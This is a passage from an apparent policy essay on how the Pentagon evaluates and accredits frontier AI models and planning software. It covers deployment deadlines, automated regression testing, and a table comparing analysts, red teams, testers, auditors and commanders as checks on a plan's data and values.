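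Kane and Chaudhry make the most detailed case that evaluation has fallen behind. They think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago, but they argue that it didn't build enough capacity to evaluate what came through. On May 1, the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks went from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or lawyers. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its lead projects and has not announced their status.

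If each of the eight companies releases a model every three months, a new one comes out about every 11 days, and two or three are inside their 30-day window at any time. DoDI 5000.61 requires the accreditation record to identify the model's version. A four-month validation would therefore apply to a version that the vendor had already replaced.

Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so the figures are old, and they don't show how current models do when they can look things up. Their point about trust has held up better. If nobody has identified how a model fails, operators may learn to distrust it and work around it, and the department will have gained little from fielding it quickly.

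Their argument about NSPM-11 is weaker. They write that it requires the deployment of new models within a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such deadline, though a classified annex could contain one. They also object that the memorandum named no office to carry out its promises on assurance and directed no funding to them. This objection is mostly right. The memorandum specifies who must write the test methods but not who will run the tests, and its proposed AI test range depends on money from Congress.

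*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law article about the January strategy, argues that the memorandum turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". Whether that happens in practice depends on the board's decisions. If the board published its waivers and the reasons for them, outsiders could tell whether it was removing duplicate paperwork or skipping tests that mattered.

Automated testing would ease part of the conflict. A test team could keep a few hundred planning problems, some with contradictory or outdated data planted in them, and run every new model through the set overnight. Directive 3000.09 already recommends automated tools for retesting weapon software after changes. A model that stopped detecting a missile with an impossible range would fail the test before it reached any headquarters.

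Even a perfect test of this kind would not examine the commander's values, and a better model can produce better plans for the wrong goal. Both sides of the argument over testing focus mainly on the software.

### Who is in a position to object

Several people could question a value before or after it shapes a plan. They differ in what they see, when they see it and what they can do about it.

| Checker | What they see | When | Independence | Power over the plan |
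|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst's peers** | The number and the reasoning behind it | As the analyst enters it | Low, since they share sources and a deadline | Can persuade |
| **Operations researchers** | The whole model, and which inputs change the answer | Before and during planning | Moderate, if they work on the same staff | Can rerun the solver and warn the commander |
| **Red team** | The plan and its assumptions about Red | During planning, if there is a team | Fairly high, though it may answer to the same commander | Can object |
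| **Accreditation agent** | The model, its test record and sample data | Before use | Varies, since the instruction sets no standard | None, but can advise against approving the model |
| **Test office** | How the system performs in trials | Mainly before fielding | High, since it is outside the services | None, but can report that the system failed |
| **Inspectors and auditors** | Whatever records the staff kept | Usually months or years later | High | None |
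| **Commander** | A summary and a recommendation | At approval | Low, since the commander sets the weights | Can reject it |

The people who know about problems in the data are not the ones with the authority to stop a plan. A colleague sitting next to the analyst may know that a missile range comes from a three-year-old report, but has no power to delay the plan. The commander can stop it, but usually sees only three options on a slide, much as SCEPTER's human reviewers would see only a few finished plans. The accreditation agent and the test office have probably finished their work before anyone enters the data for the specific operation.

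The best person to check a model or its data depends on the error. If a planner copies a hit probability from the wrong row of a table, a colleague who knows the weapon is most likely to notice. If a program ignores one of its inputs, a tester or an operations researcher is more likely to find the problem. A red team is needed to question the zero-sum assumption, because peers may never have heard anyone on the staff doubt it.

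Auditors come too late to change the current plan, but they can change how a staff handles the next one. They are good at noticing missing records, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) did when it criticized the Coast Guard's risk model, which the service has formally accredited. They are much less likely to know that a terminal should have been scored 7 instead of 4.

Inspectors depend on the records the staff saved. DoDI 5000.61 requires DoD components to keep their validation plans and results under federal records law. If the staff doesn't also save the values it enters into the simulator, an inspector who arrives a year later may find the simulator well documented but no record of the value that determined the choice of plan.

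Complete independence isn't desirable when validating payoffs. An outside expert can correct a commander's figure for fuel consumption but has no authority to decide how many casualties a bridge is worth. The expert can still check that the commander's values are consistent with each other and with orders from above, and point out the trade-offs they imply. If the commander accepts those trade-offs, the staff has at least confirmed that the numbers reflect a decision.

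A headquarters could also let the operations researcher hold a recommendation until the solver has run with both ends of any disputed range. The commander could overrule the hold, but only by giving a reason in writing. CENTCOM's commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Iran campaign, and they might have bypassed a hold as well, but they would have had to sign a written explanation.
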